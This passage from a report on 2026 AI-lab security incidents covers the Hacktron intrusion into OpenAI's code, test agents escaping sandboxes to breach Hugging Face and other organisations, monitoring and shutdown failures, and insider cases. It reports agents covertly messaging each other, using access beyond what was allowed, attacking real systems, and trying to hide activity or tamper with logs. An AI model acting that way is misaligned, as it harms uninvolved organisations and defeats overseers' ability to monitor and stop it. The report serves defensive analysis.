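The researchers got from their first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report, which was fast for a Saturday. It didn't have to wait for Discourse, because narrower tokens blocked the path to the repository even if the forum was still vulnerable. Mint reports that Discourse fixed its flaw on 25 July, two days before the date in the researchers' timeline. Discourse may have repaired the forums it hosts before it had a fix for everyone else, but this isn't in either account.

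The researchers entered employees' accounts several hours after reporting the flaw, and said they did so to demonstrate its practical impact. Using their own accounts, they could have shown that a forum token opened ChatGPT, but not that the same path led to OpenAI's code. The demonstration made the report much harder to dismiss as a forum problem. But the employees had not agreed to it, and a company could reasonably prefer that researchers ask first.

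The researchers controlled the forum for at least two hours before reporting anything, and their timeline contains no sign that OpenAI noticed them in that time. It is also unknown how long the tokens had granted too much access. OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and logged out the sessions, which would also have cut off any other intruder still using them. Only OpenAI's logs could show whether anyone had used the same path earlier, and OpenAI has not addressed this in its published replies.

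### One pull request

The researchers proved their access by opening a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers review before it becomes part of the code. Mint reports that the request added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") and links to the researchers' X accounts to a documentation file. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the change. The request was number 1186742, and GitHub numbers pull requests and problem reports in a single sequence, so the repository had probably received more than a million of them in total. A less conspicuous request might easily have gone unnoticed for a while.

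The pull request shows that the researchers controlled an account allowed to propose changes. It doesn't show that they could have added code to OpenAI's products, which would have required passing or bypassing review. It also doesn't show how much they could read. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, writes that they stopped short of reading OpenAI's source code, but also explains that GitHub sets read permissions for whole repositories, not individual folders. An account that can edit a documentation file can therefore ordinarily read everything else in the same repository. The researchers very probably could have copied the monorepo, or large parts of it, and OpenAI relies on their word and its own logs to conclude that they didn't.

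The researchers said they could theoretically also have reached services such as email and the workplace messaging service Slack, because people can connect these to ChatGPT and Codex. They did not test this, and an intruder could have used only the services that a particular victim had connected.

Before the fix, anyone who logged in to the forum, not only OpenAI's staff, could have lost control of their account. That included programmers who had connected Codex to their employers' code. A criminal could have found those customers as attractive a target as OpenAI's repository, though a spy might have preferred the repository. Nobody has published a count of the accounts at risk.

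Accounts of the monorepo's value also differ. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that it contained important software and algorithmic material behind the company's AI, though they did not believe it contained model weights. OpenAI told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried, that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, including the weights. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. These statements can all be true, since code can be valuable without being a company's most sensitive asset. OpenAI's statement about the weights is easier to believe, because a file of several terabytes does not belong in a code repository. Its statement about where it keeps sensitive work is harder to judge from outside, and some of its staff had long worried about how much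 anyone with access to the code could see.

RAND's levels give a rough measure of how strong the protection was. Hacktron's three skilled people, working for less than three days, were much closer to the opportunistic professionals whom level 2 should mostly stop than to a state operation. One successful attack does not prove that a company falls below a level, because each level requires stopping only most attempts. RAND also defined the levels for protecting weights, and OpenAI may have set a lower target for this repository. Still, until OpenAI fixed its side on 25 July, an attacker with fairly ordinary resources could get into the monorepo.

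### What the $6,500 was for

OpenAI started its bug bounty three weeks after the leak of chat titles, offering from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). It later raised the maximum to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the path to AGI*), so Hacktron's award was 6.5% of the maximum at the time.

In a comment attached to the award, OpenAI said that testing against the Discourse-hosted forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program", and that the money was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for the researchers' actions against Discourse.

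Such an exclusion is reasonable because OpenAI cannot authorise strangers to attack another company's servers. A bounty for break-ins at suppliers would encourage people to attack firms that had never agreed to it, and a careless test could disrupt those firms' other customers. Discourse has its own bounty programme, where the researchers reported the image flaw.

But the exclusion also steered honest researchers away from the connection that failed, and it would not have stopped a thief. The tokens were on the forum's server, so researchers who followed the rules would have had trouble discovering how powerful they were. Mint says the work took place under a safe-harbour arrangement, in which a company promises not to pursue researchers who follow its rules. If OpenAI's comment is right, that promise presumably did not cover the break-in at the forum, and cautious researchers would have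 stayed away.

OpenAI could have kept the ban and still had the connection tested. It could have set up a copy of the forum with invented users and let researchers take it over. It could also have offered bounties for reports of any harm that a hostile forum could cause to OpenAI accounts, without asking anyone to seize the real forum. Either step would have meant planning for the supplier's failure, which is roughly what RAND means by a security mindset. In March 2026, OpenAI had already opened a second bounty programme for safety and abuse risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, but it concerned the misuse of AI products (OpenAI, 2026).

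Whether $6,500 was too little depends partly on what a bounty is supposed to pay for. It was reasonable as payment for effort. The researchers said the OpenAI part took an agent a few days and people a few hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*. The whole HEIF Heist project took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI usage. The award more than covered the AI bill, but not the researchers' combined six months of salary.

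The payment looks low relative to the harm avoided. OpenAI may have priced the token flaw in isolation, and on its own the flaw is harmless until an intruder controls a connected site. But Hacktron had shown that an intruder could control one and use it to reach employees' accounts and internal code. A less scrupulous researcher could have sold the same finding. Publicity was worth a lot to a start-up like Hacktron, but an individual researcher may have no business to promote.

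OpenAI raised its bug bounty awards in the autumn. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products can now earn a basic award of up to $30,000. The basic maximum for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, although bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The biggest change was to ordinary awards, which OpenAI evidently thought had been too low. It agreed to top up awards from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's was about two months old and so did not qualify. The $5,000 award for the share-link flaw in October probably fell within the period.

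OpenAI also hired the people who had found the gap. Zhang's *Partnering with OpenAI* announces that Hacktron's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and give priority to testing connections with third-party services. That is the right priority, and the arrangement also removes the legal awkwardness, at least where the suppliers agree. However, a public programme would bring in many more researchers than one firm can.

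### A new model and a working attack

The researchers used Anthropic's AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them discover that the forum software lacked the libheif fix, but NDTV Profit quotes them as saying it then "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on Friday 24 July. Plumb reports that the new model took four hours to produce a working attack on a Discourse site the researchers had set up themselves. They had broken into OpenAI's forum by early Saturday.

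This is unusually direct evidence of what a new model can change, because the same people worked on the same flaw in the same week. But it is only one trial, and some of what the researchers learned from the failed sessions may have helped the second model. A fair test would give both models the same starting material many times and compare how often each succeeded.

Even so, the result matters to defenders because they rely on the delay between the discovery of a flaw and the first working attack. Many companies take weeks to install a repair. They have often got away with it because turning a known flaw into a reliable attack took rare skill and a lot of time. We can write the dangerous period as:

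days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until an attack works

If the result is negative, the repair arrived in time and the exposure is zero. For example, a company that installs repairs after 30 days is safe if attackers need 45 days to build an attack. If they need only two days, the company is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs repairs as quickly as before.

The forum's case was worse than this example because the fix it lacked was more than six months old. Nobody seems to have labelled it as a security fix, so tools that look for published vulnerabilities may not have flagged the flaw, and CVSS and EPSS cannot score a flaw that has no record. Attackers can still find clues in public code changes by comparing the new version with the old one and working out what the change fixed. AI agents can easily do this across thousands of libraries, a task that would take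 a person great patience.

Other measurements also suggest that attacks are becoming cheap. Anthropic tested models from 2025 on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In a simulation covering 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, two models each found two new flaws and produced attacks worth $3,694. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. The profit was tiny, and a smart contract is a very different target from an image library. But the cost matters more than the profit, because an attacker with a more valuable target could afford many such runs.

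The Hacktron case is limited evidence about attackers in general. Hacktron's *Why Mythos Doesn't Matter to Us* attributes results such as a browser exploit written by Claude to "a skilled operator in the loop", someone who knows what to look for and when to correct the model. The OpenAI intrusion involved three such people. They suspected the link between the forum and ChatGPT before they had a way into the forum, and choosing that target may have been their most valuable contribution. A beginner with the same model would probably have spent the weekend attacking Discourse itself.

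Access restrictions also matter. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* notes that Anthropic blocked exploit generation in Opus 5 at its release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers had a special version of Claude for qualified cybersecurity practitioners, so an ordinary subscriber might not have got the same help. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5, the model that made the difference at OpenAI, was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks.

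Such restrictions give defenders some time, but perhaps not much. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *The Defender's Window* that several companies have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, with hacking abilities only a few months behind the best. OpenAI sells restricted access to its own models and has an interest in saying that defenders need them soon. If the estimate is right, attacks that require a vetted account in July may be possible by winter for anyone who rents a computer to run an open-weight model.

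Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, an automated operation that continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws, and a recent security sprint involving more than 250 people. This should help with flaws in OpenAI's own code, and a model asked to examine the sign-in system might well have flagged the powerful tokens. It would help less with the libheif problem, where a fix existed but had not reached the server. Discourse had to tell people who host their own forums to rebuild the whole installation, because an ordinary update through the web page might leave the old library in place. Some will take months to do so. For flaws like this, it is safer to assume that an attack will come before the fix and to limit what the attacker can reach.

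### What a coding agent adds to a stolen account

In the past, someone who stole a ChatGPT account gained access mainly to the owner's conversations. If the owner has connected Codex to a code repository, the thief can now use that connection too. The owner approves the connection once, and the agent keeps the permission for later tasks. Two-factor authentication on GitHub offers little protection, because the thief gives instructions to an agent that already has access.

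The agent also makes the stolen access easier to use. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have deterred some intruders in the past. An intruder could have spent days working out which folders mattered. A coding agent is built to search a large body of code and explain how the parts fit together, and it can do this for an intruder as readily as for an employee.

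Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that monorepos are not dangerous in themselves but concentrate risk. He recommended starting "with the credential" rather than the agent, meaning the login or token under which the agent works. A company should be able to say quickly which repositories the credential lets the agent read, which it lets the agent change, and which other systems it gives access to. He advised giving agents their own identities, separate from employees', with short-lived credentials and the narrowest permissions the work allows.

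Some of these measures would have helped more than others. GitHub can issue credentials that expire after an hour, which helps if someone steals the credential itself. But the intruders controlled the account that gave Codex its instructions, and the service would presumably have obtained a new credential for each task. Read-only access for the agent would have prevented the pull request but not the copying of code. Required reviews keep bad changes out of the product, but they don't stop the person proposing them from reading the code.

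A separate identity for the agent would help only if it had fewer permissions than the employee, or if using it required a fresh login. OpenAI could, for instance, have required a hardware key before Codex opened internal code from a new device. This would have annoyed employees, particularly when agents work for hours without supervision, but it would have stopped someone who had only a token from the forum.

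Avakian also thought that code with different security needs may belong in different repositories. GitHub can restrict an agent to selected repositories but not to selected folders within one, so splitting up the code can limit what an agent reads. It also makes changes across projects harder for programmers and agents, and the ease of making such changes is the main attraction of a monorepo. OpenAI says it already stores its most sensitive work separately. That would have protected the work from this intrusion only if the employees whose accounts the researchers could enter had not also connected Codex to those repositories.

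## Test environments that did not hold, 2026

About two weeks before Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code, some of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets. The agents were running on models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

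Developers test how well a new model can hack so that they can decide what safeguards it needs before release. They turn off some safeguards during these tests so that they measure only the model. Containing the model then depends on the test environment. Several of these environments failed in 2026, mostly for reasons familiar to security engineers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, virtual computers isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages and can fetch more from outside. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies Artifactory as the agents' main way out of the sandboxes. The program had previously unknown flaws, which even a careful company could have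 missed. But OpenAI had also given many test runs the same Artifactory login, and agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave messages for one another.

OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message exchange, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn how significant this was |
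| 27 June | An alert led responders to the tests and the message exchange | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory broke down, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

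Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

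Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. Although OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, it was slow to detect it. Fortune (2026) initially reported that the agents had been loose for a week. OpenAI's later timeline implies that the alert on 19 July came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first gained it through Artifactory on 26 May.

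OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message exchange, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The main failures seem to have been in communication and judgement, since the tools raised alerts in June and early July but people decided that the tests could continue.

The slow shutdown on 19 July also gave agents time, after the alert, to take administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI describes the cluster as supporting its virtual machines, not as a store for models. Under RAND's rule, the intrusion would count as a step towards the model weights if any of those secrets gave access to a system that leads to them.

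OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be a slight overestimate, because OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts. By 24 July it had identified six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

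The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security-testing company, provided the environment. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet, so Claude could reach it without breaking out of the test environment.

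Four of the runs attacked the same organisation, which happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In the fifth, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the first breach went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic identified the breaches on 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but it could not immediately reach the third. It published its findings on 30 July.

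Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these runs. If reviewers read a random share *s* of the transcripts, their chance of seeing at least one of the six is:

1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

Reading 1% of the transcripts gives about a 6% chance of finding the problem, and reading 10% gives about a 47% chance. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs live or checking every internet path before testing could have revealed the problem sooner. Checking the paths takes little effort, since trying to open an outside website from a test machine would probably have exposed the mistake.

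Irregular's environment had also let OpenAI's models onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) said one of them broke into a real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The same announcement describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access so agents could download tools. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted targets in 19 events. The institute's monitoring detected this three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Meta disclosed a break-in during a security test in August and also blamed a misconfiguration, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

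### Tools without regular security reviews

In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews, and it has reassigned some engineers to security. In its statement, OpenAI did not say when the reviews began or whether a bad result can stop a test.

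Reuters' sources were anonymous, and Reuters did not attribute the July escape to a missing review, but the sources' account fits what happened. OpenAI's technical report says that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from a change to a system that does not look important for security. Artifactory was easy to overlook because researchers mainly saw it as a convenient way to install software. A review might not have found the unknown flaws in Artifactory, but it could have shown that the program connected the sandboxes to the internet, and it could have led OpenAI to give each test run a separate login.

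### September, and more than 100 notices

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot through another gap in the network restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says that OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* says that monitoring flagged the activity within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

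The automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. In August, OpenAI had said that responders should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route and the monitoring system had rated the alerts too low. Detection had improved greatly since July, but stopping a run was still slow.

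OpenAI was also searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* points out that a notice does not necessarily mean agents had breached the recipient's systems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents had also sent OpenAI's own training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI had removed users' images from hosting sites.

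An agent got into an Australian government health portal without authorisation on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data.

In another case, a swarm of agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. OpenAI had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning the models behaved in ways it did not intend, and so had not handled it as a security incident. It told SiliconANGLE that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases. That may explain why OpenAI did not disclose the episode earlier, but the people running the wiki needed to know about it regardless of how OpenAI classified it.

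### An attacker that starts inside

In the earlier cases, outsiders got into a developer's systems or saw data that it had failed to protect. Here the attacker was the developer's own AI system. The developer had told it to hack something, and it started inside the developer's network or a supplier's. Defences against outside intruders are little help in this situation, so the developer has to control and monitor outgoing connections, including those of any shared service the AI system can use.

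The developer also needs logs that the system under test cannot change. According to the security company Asymmetric Security, cited by SGGP, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity after accessing government websites without permission. In the Hugging Face tests, some agents tried to tamper with their message logs, though OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had affected the records its monitors used.

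Most of the harm falls on outsiders, who had not agreed to the test and could not fix the sandbox. If its own customers lose nothing, a developer has less commercial reason to look for such failures than for leaks of user data. The victims may also depend on the developer to tell them what happened. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned whether OpenAI's test was worth the risk and said the company had not built a secure enough sandbox (HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*).

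### Misconfiguration or unreadiness

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This view is well supported, since the connection was open, the instructions were false, and Claude used only basic techniques. The cases at Irregular also look like one supplier's mistake affecting two developers rather than two independent signs of weakness. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) similarly attributes OpenAI's July case to excessive access and weak isolation, and rejects talk of an AI "takeover".

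OpenAI ran the July environment itself, chose the shared login and resumed the tests, so a supplier's mistake cannot explain that case. The misconfiguration does not fully explain Claude's behaviour either, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer internal model stopped once it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

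The two views are also compatible, because a more capable model makes an ordinary mistake more dangerous. In simple terms:

expected harm = chance that the environment fails × harm the model does outside

If a new model could do ten times as much damage outside its test environment, the developer would have to make failures ten times rarer to keep the expected harm the same. A company can therefore become less ready for its next model even if its security does not get worse.

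The unknown flaws in Artifactory are fairly weak evidence of unreadiness. The decisions to continue after the alerts in June and July are much stronger evidence, as is the failed shutdown in September. In the companies' favour, Anthropic found and published its own failures within days of starting to look, and OpenAI cut its detection time from days to minutes. The AI Security Institute's trouble also suggests that even specialists find such tests hard to contain, so a single escape is weaker evidence about the company where it happened.

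Even so, these cases bear more directly on readiness than a leaked chat title or an exposed draft does, because the failures occurred in the systems developers use to test powerful models.

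## Break-ins to internal messages, and insiders

Employees of AI developers discuss unfinished research in chat channels, shared documents and meetings. An outsider who gets into those channels, or hears from an employee what colleagues have said, can learn how a model works without access to the machines that store it.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Two unnamed people described the intrusion to the New York Times, whose report The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A later Reuters report in The Indian Express says the stolen details concerned GPT-4.

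Executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI. They thought the hacker was a private individual, knew of no link to another country's government, and so saw no danger to national security in the theft. The public learned of it in July 2024.

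That same spring, OpenAI explained the leak of ChatGPT users' chat titles within days. One likely reason for the difference is that privacy law protects users' data, while a company that loses only its own ideas has no similar duty to report the loss. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual also offered little reassurance, since a private individual can sell stolen information to a government. The FBI would have been better able than OpenAI to identify the hacker.

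OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, the restrictions on other channels worked, but details of GPT-4 were in channels every employee could read, so any employee's login would have been enough to get them. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the hacker got in. Outsiders also don't know what the hacker read, so they cannot tell how much it would have helped a competitor.

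### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In early October 2026 the start-up Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal data and messaging systems. The Washington Post reported this on 26 October, based on a draft of Cathedral's report. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, Cathedral used flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral notified the software's makers but withheld their names for security reasons.

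Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contacts for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic closed the route Cathedral had used, told federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

The two companies agree that the break-in happened, but several important claims rest on one side's word:

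| Claim | Source of the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agents needed less than 12 hours | Cathedral | Anthropic says several days of failed attempts came first |
| The agents reached Slack messages about advanced models | Cathedral | Anthropic's confirmation covers sales, human resources and IT systems |
| Cathedral did not reach customers' chats with Claude, code or weights | Anthropic | No independent confirmation |
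| Nobody else used the flaws | Anthropic | It found no sign of this, which depends on its logs and its suppliers' |
| Cathedral did not disclose all its activity, as the bug bounty's rules require | Anthropic | Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum |

Cathedral's reply to the last charge does not really answer it, because a researcher can read very little and still fail to report some of it. If Cathedral did leave something out, Anthropic would have to work out from its logs what else Cathedral had seen.

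The 12-hour figure also needs care, because 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral first spent several days attacking the company's own software without success, and only then turned to its suppliers' tools. This is mild evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) goes further and argues that each AI laboratory is two companies, one guarding models like a vault and the other running an ordinary office, and that recent intrusions failed to breach the first. But Hacktron's researchers chose to stop after reaching OpenAI's code, and several days of attempts by one start-up are a modest test of how well a laboratory protects its models.

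Cathedral got in through a kind of connection that many companies have. Sales and meeting tools need to read some of a company's contacts, calendars or messages, so an intruder who controls one of these tools can often read them too. Fixing the flaw stops that attack, but another flaw in the tool would expose the same data unless the company also reduces what the tool can read.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers much better, but he called such connections a huge problem for every company. Security researchers quoted in TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* also blamed a basic lapse with outside software rather than a sophisticated AI attack.

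Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. By then, Cathedral had already reached salaries and transcripts. Anthropic still did better than in the Mythos case, where it appears to have learned of the unauthorised use from a reporter.

Both companies had reasons to shape the story. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and to businesses, had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, and was valued by its investors at $1.4 billion. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public only hours before the Post's story appeared. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes an unnamed senior administration official who said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. TechRadar objects to that description because one of the founders had been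 the Pentagon's chief data officer. A state would probably be capable of a similar break-in, but Cathedral's success is not evidence that one has happened.

Official attitudes have changed a great deal since the first break-in. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. The administration official compared the importance of such technology in 2026 to that of nuclear weapons.

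### Two criminal cases

An insider already has an account, a badge and colleagues who answer questions. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee whom prosecutors had accused of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The FBI had arrested him in March 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the original indictment, which charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies while employed at Google.

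The second case has not reached trial. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Kanchwala (2026) summarises the criminal complaint in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, and the company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier. The complaint alleges that Alfozan planted it, had no authority to attend meetings in that room, and returned on 5 October to look behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

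He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent and had not entered a plea by 20 October.

Prosecutors suggest a link to Saudi Arabia. In a detention memo described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), they say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit the arrested OpenAI employee for an AI venture, and that he had a one-way ticket there for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Prosecutors write that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

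Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk. On 24 November he ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). No court has convicted Alfozan, and the complaint does not allege spying.

If the allegations are true, the case shows that some network controls do little against a person inside the building. An egress limit cannot stop a recorder from capturing a conversation about research plans. OpenAI's physical security worked fairly well, since staff found the device within days. The company then identified a suspect, went to the FBI and dismissed him, a much firmer response than in 2023. It said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

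Governments may also recruit insiders to get user data. The Straits Times reports that in 2022 a jury found a former Twitter worker guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics. A second former employee, facing a similar accusation, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In their view, controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

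Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after the theft of the GPT-4 details. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called his dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

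Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

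Most of Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people who left over such disagreements may remember them selectively. But the memo dates from 2023, so its warning does not depend on hindsight. Staff had also complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of unrelated projects, and Hacktron's intrusion later showed that an outsider could get the same access. The August reassignment of a quarter of the company's production engineers shows that management now takes the problem seriously, but it also suggests that security had been in poor shape.

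### What compartmentalisation costs

Research is easier to protect if fewer people know it. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the leading laboratories have access to the most important secrets, while only dozens at a given laboratory need the key details of a given breakthrough. If each person had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, the invented figure from the Mythos example, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95% with 3,000 people and about 5% with 50.

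But AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that culture because it attracts employees and helps them find new ideas. In a compartmentalised company, one team can spend months on a method that another has already found useless, and fewer colleagues can spot a mistake. The same dispute arose in nuclear physics in 1939, when Leo Szilard wanted to keep fission results from the Nazis and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

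Silos can also make a company less safe. In July 2026, for example, the leaders of OpenAI's response to the Artifactory breakdown had not heard what colleagues already knew about the agents. Secrecy rules do not seem to have caused that failure, but strict rules would make similar failures more likely unless teams could still share incident reports with each other.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research but thinks the exchange is clearly worthwhile. He argues that keeping a national lead while working at 90% of full speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He also sees a collective problem, because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, while the whole country benefits from its secrecy. We can write his comparison as:

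progress kept = (1 − slowdown) × (1 − share leaked)

The formula leaves out what rivals discover for themselves and treats all ideas as equally valuable. With invented figures for leaks and his 10% slowdown, it gives:

| Share leaked now | Share leaked with compartmentalisation | Progress kept now | Progress kept with compartmentalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
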